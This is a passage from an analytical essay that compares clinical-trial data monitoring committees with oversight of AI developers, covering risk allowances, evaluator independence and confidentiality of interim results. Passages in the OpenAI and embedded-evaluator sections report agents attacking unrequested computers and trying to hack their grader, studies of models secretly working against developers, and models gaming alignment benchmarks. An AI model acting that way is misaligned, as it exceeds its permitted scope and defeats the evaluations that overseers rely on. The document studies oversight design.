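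By April 1991, 12 patients on moricizine and three on placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks. The results had not crossed the harm limit, and the committee voted to wait three months. By July the count was 15 to three, and the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10 per cent. The committee then recommended stopping the trial.

CAST's committee waited twice, and both delays harmed patients. Going by the complete counts, about 13 further sudden deaths occurred in the drug groups between September 1988 and April 1989, and about three in the placebo groups. But these drugs were already in wide use, and doctors believed in them so strongly that some thought it unethical to withhold them. DeMets and Friedman argue that weak evidence might have failed to change medical practice, leaving many more patients at risk. They also point out that if the first review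 had waited for a quarter or half of the expected events, the trial would have harmed more people unnecessarily.

### CHARM and the boundary its committee passed

CHARM tested candesartan, a blood-pressure drug, in 7,599 people with chronic heart failure. Its three trials enrolled different kinds of patients, and its stopping rule was based on deaths from any cause across all three. Pocock and colleagues, who were the committee's three members and its data analyst, published the results they saw. The table leaves out a first review in August 1999, when there had been only 12 deaths.

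| Review | Deaths on candesartan | Deaths on dummy pill | p-value | Limit for benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | 76 | 123 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| July 2000 | 133 | 198 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| March 2001 | 260 | 339 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| August 2001 | 387 | 474 | 0.00103 | 0.001 |
| February 2002 | 556 | 631 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| August 2002 | 682 | 756 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Final result | 886 | 945 | 0.055 | |

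In March 2001 the results crossed the boundary, but the committee voted unanimously to continue. Two of the three trials, taken separately, did not show a significant difference in deaths. Records were incomplete for the trials' main outcome, death from heart disease or hospital admission for heart failure. Patients had not been in the trials long, but doctors would prescribe candesartan for years. No earlier trial had shown that such drugs prolonged life in heart failure, and a small one had suggested they might shorten it. The members also knew that trials stopped early tend to exaggerate benefits.

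If the trial had stopped early, the reported death rate would have been 24 per cent lower on candesartan. The final reduction was 9 per cent, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The extra two years of data also showed clearly that the drug reduced the main outcome, by 16 per cent.

The people who made this decision also wrote the account of it, after the outcome had favoured them, but the later results support them fairly well. From March 2001 to the end of the trial, there were 626 deaths on candesartan and 606 on placebo, so continuing did not visibly increase deaths in the placebo group, though it probably led to some avoidable hospital stays there. Pocock and colleagues suggest that candesartan's effect on survival may have come mostly in the first year, in which case the early difference was real but did not grow. They found that pattern only after the trial, so this possible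 explanation is untested.

CAST and CHARM do not show that committees can safely ignore boundaries. CHARM's committee saw a possible benefit and could wait for better evidence while the drug appeared to be doing no harm. In CAST, a similar wait meant giving patients a drug that was probably killing them.

### Do trials stopped early exaggerate?

A trial that stops because its results look good is more likely than others to have been lucky. Bassler and colleagues (2010) estimated the size of this effect by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times the relative risk in the others. For example, if the completed trials of a drug showed a 20 per cent reduction in deaths, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43 per cent.

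The gap was largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events, and it appeared whether or not a trial had used a formal stopping rule. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit. An earlier review, *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, found that half of such trials stopped with 66 events or fewer.

Critics replied in the same journal, *JAMA*. In one letter, under the heading *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, they alleged an "important scientific and logical error" that made the conclusions invalid.

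Comparing stopped trials with completed ones exaggerates how much the stopped trials overstate a drug's benefit, as a small invented example shows. Suppose the true benefit is 10 points, and each half of a trial is equally likely to show 5 or 15 by chance. Trials that show 15 at the halfway point stop and report 15. The others continue and report 5 or 10, with an average of 7.5. The stopped trials overstate the true benefit by half, but they report twice the benefit of the completed trials, because the completed trials all had low results in their first half. If a reviewer averages all the trials and gives the completed ones double weight for having twice the data, the result is exactly 10.

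So the 0.71 probably overstates the exaggeration in trials that stopped under a proper rule. But a stopped trial's own estimate may still be inaccurate. In the example, anyone who read only the stopped trials would believe the benefit was 15.

The exaggeration of the benefit is not always large. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots after a stroke, which crossed its stopping boundary with 174 of 690 planned patients. Including the 47 others already enrolled barely changed the estimated benefit. This is weak reassurance, since most of the patients in the second estimate were also in the first.

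In a *JAMA* editorial, Pocock (2005) urged sponsors seeking approval for a drug not to stop a trial early without overwhelming evidence that the drug is better. Regulators also need to know whether the drug is safe, and a short trial provides less evidence about safety.

### Spending a risk allowance

Alpha spending resembles a risk allowance for AI. In an invented example, a government allows a one per cent chance of catastrophe over ten years, and companies want to build four models, one after another. Outside evaluators estimate that training and releasing them would add 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40 percentage points of risk.

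After three models, developers have used 0.65 points. The fourth would bring the total to 1.05, so they must halt before training it. The government could also ration the allowance over time, as a spending function does. If it permitted only 0.30 points in the first five years, developers would have to delay the second model, which would bring the total to 0.35.

Both methods fix a total in advance and count every use against it. A committee that finds nothing at one look has still used that look's alpha, and a model has still used part of the risk allowance even if it causes no catastrophe. Without such a rule, a government could approve a long series of models that each looked acceptable alone but together carried too much risk, much as testing at the 5 per cent level at each of five looks raises the overall chance of a false positive to 14 per cent.

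The two totals measure very different things, however. Alpha is the probability of declaring that a drug has an effect when it has none. Statisticians can calculate it before the first patient enrols, without knowing anything about the actual drug, because they assume the drug has no effect and know how chance behaves when patients are assigned at random. Spending alpha doesn't by itself hurt anyone.

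A risk allowance is a probability of catastrophe. Each time a developer uses some of it, people face a real danger, and somebody has to estimate its size. CAST's committee could compare the 35 sudden deaths on the drugs with the 13 on placebo. Evaluators of an AI model have no control group, because there is no otherwise identical world in which the developer never built the model. They have to rely on tests, smaller incidents and expert judgement, and specialists disagree about how much these reveal.

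Suppose a second team of evaluators believes that every estimate in the example is ten times too low, and therefore that the first model alone uses the full one per cent. Seeing no catastrophe from the first three models would do little to show which team is right. The chance of that outcome is 99.4 per cent if the first team is right and 93.6 per cent if the second is, so it is only about 1.06 times as likely under the lower estimates as under the higher ones.

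A boundary for benefit keeps a committee from acting too soon on weak evidence, while a risk allowance is supposed to keep a government from acting too late. A halt body that copied O'Brien and Fleming's limits would require the strongest evidence of danger at the start, when it had the least. CAST's looser harm boundary is a better model, although it still depended on counting deaths in two comparable groups.

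A cautious government could count each model against the allowance at the highest credible estimate. In the example, it would halt development after the first model. If the lower estimates were correct, nine-tenths of the allowance would remain.

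## Independence from the party being overseen

A monitoring committee should be independent of the sponsor, and a body that tracked a risk allowance for AI would need to be independent of the developers. But a committee member who owns no shares in the sponsor may still rely on tables that the sponsor's staff prepared. The sponsor may also be able to dismiss the member, or may ignore the committee's advice. Assessing any overseer's independence therefore means asking whether it has a financial interest in the result, who controls the analysis it relies on, who appoints and removes its members, and whether its decisions take effect.

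### What the trial guidance recommends

FDA's 2024 draft and CTTI's 2025 recommendations cover all four, though neither binds sponsors. In FDA guidance, the word "should" marks a suggestion.

FDA asks sponsors to check whether a candidate has financial holdings whose value the trial could substantially affect. It also advises against ongoing financial ties to the sponsor's direct competitors. In the heart-tablet trial, a cardiologist who advised the maker of a rival drug might gain if the tablet failed. FDA also says that people known for strong views for or against a treatment are usually unsuitable.

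CTTI generally accepts old connections, because senior researchers have often worked with the sponsor before. If a member served several years ago on a committee for one of the sponsor's other products, disclosure is enough. Members should report their connections at every meeting and may have to resign over a serious one. CTTI also advises against meeting in "particularly luxurious locations".

A member with no financial interest can still reach the wrong conclusion from incomplete tables, so control of the analysis matters too. FDA prefers an outside statistician and lets the committee request analyses that the trial's statistical plan does not include. CTTI describes separate jobs for a data centre, which collects and checks the hospitals' records, and an analysis centre, which turns them into reports for the committee. The analysis centre should receive new data on a regular schedule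 from the start of the trial, not only before meetings, so that the committee can ask a new question at any time.

The guidance is weakest on appointment and removal. CTTI makes the sponsor responsible for choosing both the committee and the analysis centre. FDA wants the charter to state the criteria for selecting members, but neither FDA nor CTTI limits the grounds for removing them. A sponsor that wanted to remove a difficult member would have to follow the charter and, if it took FDA's advice, explain the removal to the agency.

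Data monitoring committees are free to decide only what to advise. CTTI wants committees in government-funded trials to be able to meet without staff from the sponsoring agency, but its model charter still describes their authority as advisory.

### Why sponsors choose and pay the members

A company selects and pays the committee members who judge its drug, which may seem odd. The practical defence is that someone has to pay them, and their fee for attending meetings is the same whatever they recommend. The company also needs doctors and regulators to believe the trial's results, so it has a reason to choose people they respect.

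A fixed fee does not remove every incentive, because members may hope to serve again, and a statistician with a reputation for stopping trials might receive fewer invitations. CTTI acknowledges that the pool of trained people is small and suggests that professional societies keep databases of experienced members. A regulator or funder could use such a database to appoint members itself, although CTTI does not propose that.

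Confidentiality gives a data monitoring committee some protection from the sponsor. A sponsor that cannot see the interim data cannot tell which members are leaning towards stopping the trial, so it would not know whom to replace. An AI company, however, normally sees its own test results before any outsider does, and can guess which evaluator is about to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

### The VIGOR trial

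Merck's VIGOR trial shows how hard it is to interpret a decision by a committee whose independence is in doubt. The trial tested whether rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis.

According to NPR's *Timeline: The Rise and Fall of Vioxx* (2007), the monitoring committee saw that by 1 November 1999, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The committee found the trend troubling but the numbers small, and let the trial continue. In December the risk was still about twice as high on rofecoxib. The committee voted again to continue, and asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart problems before the trial ended.

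The November figures give a z-score of about 3.5, or p = 0.0005. That would have crossed the limit for harm that CHARM's committee used after its first 18 months. But the comparison was with naproxen, an active drug, so the gap could have meant that rofecoxib damaged the heart, that naproxen protected it, or both. Rofecoxib also had a benefit, as patients taking it had about half as many serious stomach problems as those taking naproxen in the final results.

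In February 2000 the committee's chair disclosed to Merck that he and his wife owned $72,975 of its shares. In March, according to NPR, Merck agreed to pay him $5,000 a day for 12 days of consulting over two years. The disclosure and the agreement both came after the December vote, though the couple may have already owned the shares by then. Under FDA's current draft guidance, the shares would be a conflict for the sponsor to weigh, and the consulting would be a financial relationship to avoid while the trial was running. FDA had no final guidance on these committees until 2006.

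This doesn't show why the committee voted as it did. CAST's committee also let its trial continue after seeing a z-score of 3.43, when its members did not know which group was taking the drugs. But the chair's ties made the decision harder to defend. With a rule against such ties, no one has to guess at a member's motives.

VIGOR also fell short on independent control of the analysis. The statistician who presented the comparison to the committee worked for Merck. The trial stopped counting heart problems about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, and three heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib occurred in between. In 2005, editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, complained that the paper had left out those heart attacks. The researchers replied that they had fixed the date in advance. An outside analysis centre might have chosen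 the same date, but its choice would not have raised the same suspicion.

Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after the monitoring committee of a later placebo-controlled trial of the drug recommended stopping the trial because of heart attacks and strokes.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Unlike drug monitoring committees, which lack the power to halt a trial, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member when the board created it in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all OpenAI directors.

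In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise nonprofits in their states, allowed this after OpenAI made commitments to them. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement, OpenAI's safety committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

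That makes the committee strong on freedom to decide and weaker on the other three tests. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which owned about 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed and so becomes richer as the company does. The nonprofit's board chooses the committee's members, and most of its directors also sat on the company's board at that time. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, which is like having a drug sponsor's executives present the death counts in a trial.

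The power also has a gap, because the undertakings refer to halting releases, and some of the most serious incidents have involved models that were still inside the company. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes one such incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring their performance. Halting a release would not have stopped that test, which was already under way.

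How the committee uses its power is difficult to judge. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped one. The AI researcher Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI reported slowing part of its training after the incidents of that summer. From such an announcement, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee required the step, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

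### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given an outside body power over its board. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as five trustees with no financial stake in the company who would elect a growing share of its directors and choose their own successors. Directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026).

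Formally, the trustees are more independent than a drug trial's committee, whose members the sponsor picks. But Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders keep "little-understood powers" to override the trust. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check when shareholders may use those powers or what information the trustees can demand.

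The trust would also have only indirect control over a halt, because its main power is choosing directors. To stop a training run that the company wanted to continue, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to intervene or replace them with others who would. This might work in a long dispute over the company's direction, but it is poorly suited to an emergency. The arrangement also includes nothing like a monitoring committee's regular review of new results.

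### Who chooses and pays the embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company's systems, staff and internal risk assessments. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026 and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

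He compared them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic accepts that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One important difference is that bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Experts have raised concerns about companies making that choice, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

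The arrangements began on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Six of its staff have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' internal design (architecture). Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

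Anthropic says that evaluators should own no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets most of that standard. METR says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. But it uses significant free computing credit from the developers it studies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could make METR's work more expensive by withdrawing the credit, though the credit does not pay anyone's salary.

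Faculty, another evaluator working with Anthropic, has a more obvious interest. It is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude and to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it could pass Anthropic's test, but a committee member with such a continuing relationship would be a poor choice under FDA's draft.

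Anthropic also decides how much access each evaluator gets. It is developing three levels, with METR at the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic told reporters it would consider giving SecureBio wider access after that review. Starting with limited access is sensible when outsiders will handle dangerous information, but it gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied with its work.

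OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks OpenAI picked well but argues that it has not kept Altman's September promise of employee-level access, because each team receives only the access its assessment needs.

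METR now has staff assessing both companies. This is similar to one person serving on data monitoring committees for competing products, which FDA would want a drug trial's charter to address. The AI companies have been more worried about their secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR's embedded team already works apart from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, Clubic reports. A complete ban would protect secrets better, but it would prevent an evaluator from comparing different companies' practices first-hand.

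Another measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. A clinical trial sponsor's staff, by contrast, must leave before a monitoring committee's closed session. METR has asked for private interviews with employees, who might be more candid if no colleague is listening.

None of these evaluators can order a halt, and Amodei does not propose that they should. He asks them to confirm that companies have taken enough time over safety. Their influence depends largely on what they can publish, so they are weaker than a monitoring committee, whose recommendation at least forces the sponsor to make a decision.

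### METR's autumn review of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this review was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

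METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but warned that this figure was also very uncertain.

The review does fairly well on control of the analysis. METR had data on training and computing power, interviews with staff, and test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times for an earlier period of model releases, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 when it included the scores of newer, unreleased models. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It reasoned that people had answered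 with little thought, and that faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

But the data came from Anthropic. The 1.9 figure is based on Anthropic's own index of test results, and METR had nothing like hospital records from dozens of independent sites. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Other researchers therefore cannot fully check the conclusions.

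Some evidence suggests that METR's researchers were not simply confirming what they already believed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The FDA's concern about committee members with strong prior views would apply more to an evaluator whose findings always matched its predictions.

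METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic, whose safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Cotra, who works at METR, said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration," based on her reading of METR's report on the speed-up and of Anthropic's policy.

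That disagreement does not automatically trigger any action. Anthropic wrote the threshold, decides whether it has crossed it, and chooses what to do next. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy. If METR and Anthropic continue to disagree, they have no agreed procedure like CTTI's for taking the dispute to a regulator with the power to act on it.

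### Auditors and board committees under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

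Companies pay their external financial auditors, just as they pay evaluators, so American law regulates the relationship. Since 2002, a listed company's auditor has had to answer to a committee of independent directors, who hire it and set its fee. The law also bars the auditor from selling the company many other services. The same rules would give AI auditors some protection against executives who wanted a more agreeable firm. They would also raise questions about a consultancy that audited a developer while selling that developer's products.

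Companies can interpret the accord's promises differently. Anthropic describes a pledge to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", and points to the access it has given METR. OpenAI says its agreements with four organisations also fulfil its commitments. thezvi finds that plausible, though he thinks they fall short of what Altman promised earlier. If both companies are right, the accord lets companies differ considerably in how much they show outsiders.

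Board committees could also differ widely in their power. One might be able to halt a release, as OpenAI's can, while another receives only a quarterly report. Directors can act faster than outsiders and can give orders to executives. But they share responsibility for the company's commercial success, so a board committee would be more like a trial sponsor's steering committee than a data monitoring committee.

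### The case for binding decisions and secure funding

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, members of Meta's Oversight Board, argue that AI companies should accept much stronger oversight. Meta set up the Board to review the company's decisions about what users may post on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The Board can order Meta to remove or restore a post.

Yoshino and Lemos think an overseer needs the power to make some decisions that bind the company, and that the company should have to respond publicly to recommendations that are only advisory. They want funding that the company cannot take back, so that it cannot punish a decision by cutting the budget. They also think the overseer should control its own membership, with members serving fixed, staggered terms and losing their seats only for cause. In their view, the overseer should apply standards that the company cannot change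 for convenience, and publish its reasons.

These proposals address the two tests on which monitoring committees do worst, appointment and freedom to decide. Yoshino and Lemos also offer some evidence that binding power makes a difference. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions on individual posts, which Meta had to follow. The Board has also made more than 300 non-binding recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of them in whole or in part.

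The comparison is only suggestive, because recommendations tend to involve policy changes, which cost more than restoring a single post. Meta might have resisted them even if they had been binding. Halting a training run could cost an AI company far more than anything the Board has ordered. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in the model they recommend, though they acknowledge that the Board is "far from perfect".

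A company can irrevocably put money into a trust for its overseer, as Meta did for the Board, but the money eventually runs out. Unless someone else pays, the overseer must then ask the company for more. A levy on all frontier developers would avoid this and prevent any single company from threatening the budget, but it would require a law or an agreement among competitors.

The list of minimum requirements leaves out control of the analysis. This omission may matter less for a body that reviews posts, since its members can read the posts themselves. An AI overseer with binding powers and guaranteed funding could still make poor decisions if it knew only what the company's engineers chose to show it.

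### The objection that the experts work for the companies

The main practical objection to strict independence is that most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. McCandlish says that outsiders have a hard time judging how fast AI is progressing because most of the research happens inside the companies. An overseer that excluded everyone with a recent connection to a developer might be impartial but unable to tell whether a test result was alarming.

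FDA recognises the same problem in medicine, warning that too narrow a definition of independence could rule out the most knowledgeable researchers, who have usually had some dealings with companies in their field. Replacements are harder to find in AI because few people outside the frontier developers have trained a model as large as theirs, whereas universities and hospitals employ thousands of heart specialists who have never worked for a particular drug company.

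METR's review offers some support for this objection. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during the eleven weeks, and that METR was not confident in its conclusion that there would be no major obstacle in the coming year. A team that had worked at the company for years might have needed less time to understand its work.

But insiders did not have clear answers either. METR says both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. Cotra argues that nobody has an established method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass them. If the science is that immature, hiring insiders will not supply the missing expertise, and their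 employers' interests could influence how they judge doubtful cases.

Drug trials partly avoid the problem by separating the people who explain the evidence from those who judge it. FDA allows the sponsor's representatives and investigators to help a committee if rules limit which data they see, which sessions they attend and what role they play. A body overseeing AI could likewise question a company's engineers and then decide without them. It would need its own permanent analysts to check the engineers' answers, and would probably have to recruit some of these analysts from the companies. CTTI's approach to old connections would allow that if the analysts disclosed their past work. They would also have to sell any shares they still held.

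## Confidentiality of interim results

An AI overseer with its own analysts would have to decide who else could see their findings. In drug trials, a strict rule keeps almost everyone outside the monitoring committee from seeing how the treatment groups compare while the trial is running, even though the sponsor is responsible for the trial and the patients are taking the risk.

The argument for this secrecy has three premises:

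1. Early results are unstable.
2. Sponsors, doctors and patients who know the early results behave differently.
3. Their changed behaviour can ruin the trial.

If all three are true, only the people who need the results to protect patients should see them.

### The case for secrecy

Early results are unstable because they rest on few events. Researchers often summarise a trial with a hazard ratio, which is the rate of deaths or other events in the drug group divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 0.8 means that events are happening 20 per cent less often on the drug. With two groups of equal size and D events in total, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs roughly from the ratio divided by m to the ratio multiplied by m, where:

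m = e^(3.92/√D)

After 100 events, m is about 1.48, so a measured ratio of 0.8 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.54, which would mean the drug is excellent, to 1.18, which would mean it is harmful. After 400 events, the range narrows to 0.66–0.97.

People who see the early ratio may treat it less cautiously. Patients who hear that the drug is ahead may suspect that they are on the placebo and drop out, or ask their own doctors for the drug. Investigators may stop enrolling their sickest patients to avoid the risk of assigning them to the control group. The sponsor may want to enlarge the trial or change its main outcome. FDA says that the people running or sponsoring a trial rarely need to know the comparison, and that knowing it can bias how they conduct and analyse the trial.

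Keeping interim results from the sponsor also leaves it freer to change the trial. Suppose another company's trial shows that a similar drug causes strokes, and the sponsor wants to change its own trial in response. If the sponsor has not seen its interim results, nobody has good reason to suspect that they influenced the change.

Changed behaviour could ruin a trial. Suppose the heart tablet really cut deaths from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. If a quarter of the control patients heard good early news and obtained the tablet elsewhere, the death rate in their group would fall to 9.5 per cent. The difference between the groups would shrink from 2 points to 1.5, and the trial would need nearly 80 per cent more patients to detect it as reliably. The same mixing is more dangerous in a trial designed to check that a drug is safe, because it makes the groups look alike and so can make a harmful drug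 seem harmless.

The least certain part of the argument is how much releasing interim results would change people's behaviour. That depends on how dramatic the results are and whether patients can get the drug outside the trial. A small early difference between groups in a trial of an unapproved drug might change very little. But a sponsor cannot safely test this by releasing the results, because it cannot take them back if the reaction is bad.

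A patient might still object that the committee knows something about her treatment that she would want to know. The usual answer is that when she enrolled, she agreed to let other people watch the results for her. That agreement is reasonable only if the committee is competent and will speak up when it should.

### Who may see what

Under FDA's draft and CTTI's recommendations, access during a trial looks roughly like this:

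| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| Monitoring committee and its statistician | All results by treatment group |
| Separate safety reviewers, if the sponsor uses them | Usually results by group for particular side effects only |
| Sponsor and steering committee | Combined figures, the committee's recommendation and, if it wants a change, the minimum data behind it |
| Investigators and ethics boards | Relevant combined figures and safety warnings |
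| Patients | Newly identified risks |

The rule applies even when a trial isn't blinded, meaning that doctors and patients know who is taking what. Each hospital can then see how its own patients are doing, but FDA would still usually expect only the committee and its statistician to see the comparison of treatments across all hospitals.

Confidentiality has exceptions when patients need a warning. The committee can recommend a change to the consent form, and in some cases the investigators should ask patients already in the trial to consent again. A sponsor that has to notify FDA of an unexpected rise in serious harm must also notify all the trial's investigators. When an unexpected danger appears in one of two closely related trials, their committees may share confidential results with each other.

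A warning can reveal only some of the interim results. If the heart tablet caused bleeding, patients could learn about the bleeding while the counts of heart attacks and deaths stayed secret. Researchers in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone replacement therapy, revealed more. In 2000 and again in 2001, at their monitoring committee's direction, they told participants that women taking hormones had suffered more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, and that the trial was continuing because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. They stopped the trial of combined hormones in 2002. So a committee can tell patients about a danger before it is ready to recommend a halt.

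### The LIGHT trial

In 2015 Orexigen Therapeutics published an early result that the leaders of its LIGHT trial wanted to keep confidential. The trial tested whether the company's weight-loss drug, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease in about 8,900 overweight or obese people. The researchers planned to continue until 378 participants had suffered one of these events.

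FDA was willing to consider approving the drug after a quarter of those events if the results ruled out a doubling of the risk. The full trial would then have to rule out an increase of more than 40 per cent. The company needed the interim results for its application, so it had a legitimate reason to see data that a sponsor would normally not see. FDA approved the drug in September 2014.

In March 2015 Orexigen disclosed the early result in a securities filing connected with a new patent. It seemed to show that the drug protected the heart:

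| Share of planned events | Events on the drug | Events on dummy pill | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| 50 per cent | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |

By the halfway point, most of the apparent benefit had gone. Between the two looks, 55 patients on the drug had an event, compared with 43 on the placebo (the second row minus the first). Chance could easily have produced that reversal. The first result had a z-score of about 2.5, which would look convincing to someone who didn't know it was an interim result. Under the spending function that gives O'Brien-Fleming-type limits, a committee would have needed a z-score of 4.33 at that stage to declare a benefit.

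After the disclosure, the academic researchers who led LIGHT recommended ending it, and the sponsor agreed. In May 2015 they announced the end of the trial and released the halfway result. Their 2016 report in *JAMA* gave an adjusted confidence interval of 0.57 to 1.34 for that result. The upper end is just below the 40 per cent limit, but the researchers had planned to test that limit with the full number of events. They concluded that the drug's safety for the heart remained uncertain and that settling it would require a new trial.

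LIGHT is strong evidence that early results are unstable, but weaker evidence that knowing them changes behaviour, because nobody measured how many patients left or sought the drug elsewhere after the news. The trial's leaders ended it because they judged that the disclosure had compromised it, and it could no longer answer its main question even though thousands of people had taken part.

### AstraZeneca's announcement in March 2021

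A result can also mislead when it is published at the proper point in a trial. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 per cent effective at preventing symptomatic illness. The figure was based on 141 cases recorded by 17 February in its American-led trial of more than 32,000 people, which had resumed the previous autumn after a clinical hold.

The monitoring committee had seen newer data, in which the vaccine looked somewhat less effective. It objected in a letter to the company and the government agencies supporting the trial. Early the next morning, one of those agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said publicly that the committee was concerned that AstraZeneca might have used "outdated information". The institute urged the company to work with the committee on releasing accurate, up-to-date figures. According to newspapers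 that obtained the letter, effectiveness in the newer data was between 69 and 74 per cent.

AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from an interim analysis planned in advance. On 25 March it published an updated figure of 76 per cent, based on 190 cases, with a confidence interval of 68 to 82 per cent. The researchers' journal article that September gave 74 per cent.

The difference between 79 and 76 per cent is small, and the vaccine worked well on either figure. But the committee had no ordinary way to correct the public record. Its members owed the company confidentiality, and they depended on a government institute being willing to publicise their complaint. A trial funded by a company alone might have had no such institute. An AI overseer that keeps results secret would need an explicit right to correct a developer's misleading descriptions of them.

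### What developers should not know

The three premises apply unevenly to AI. Test results for an AI model can also be unstable, but an evaluator can often repeat a test hundreds of times in a few days, while clinical researchers may have to wait years for more patients to fall ill. The better reason for keeping results secret is that knowing them affects behaviour, and does so differently for the developer, the model and the public.

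A developer that knows the questions in a safety test can train its model on them, or on close imitations. The model's score then improves whether or not the model has become less dangerous. This could happen without any dishonesty, because engineers who see a bad result naturally try to fix it, and the test is their only measure of success. Cotra has a similar concern that training may have taught models to game the companies' own alignment benchmarks.

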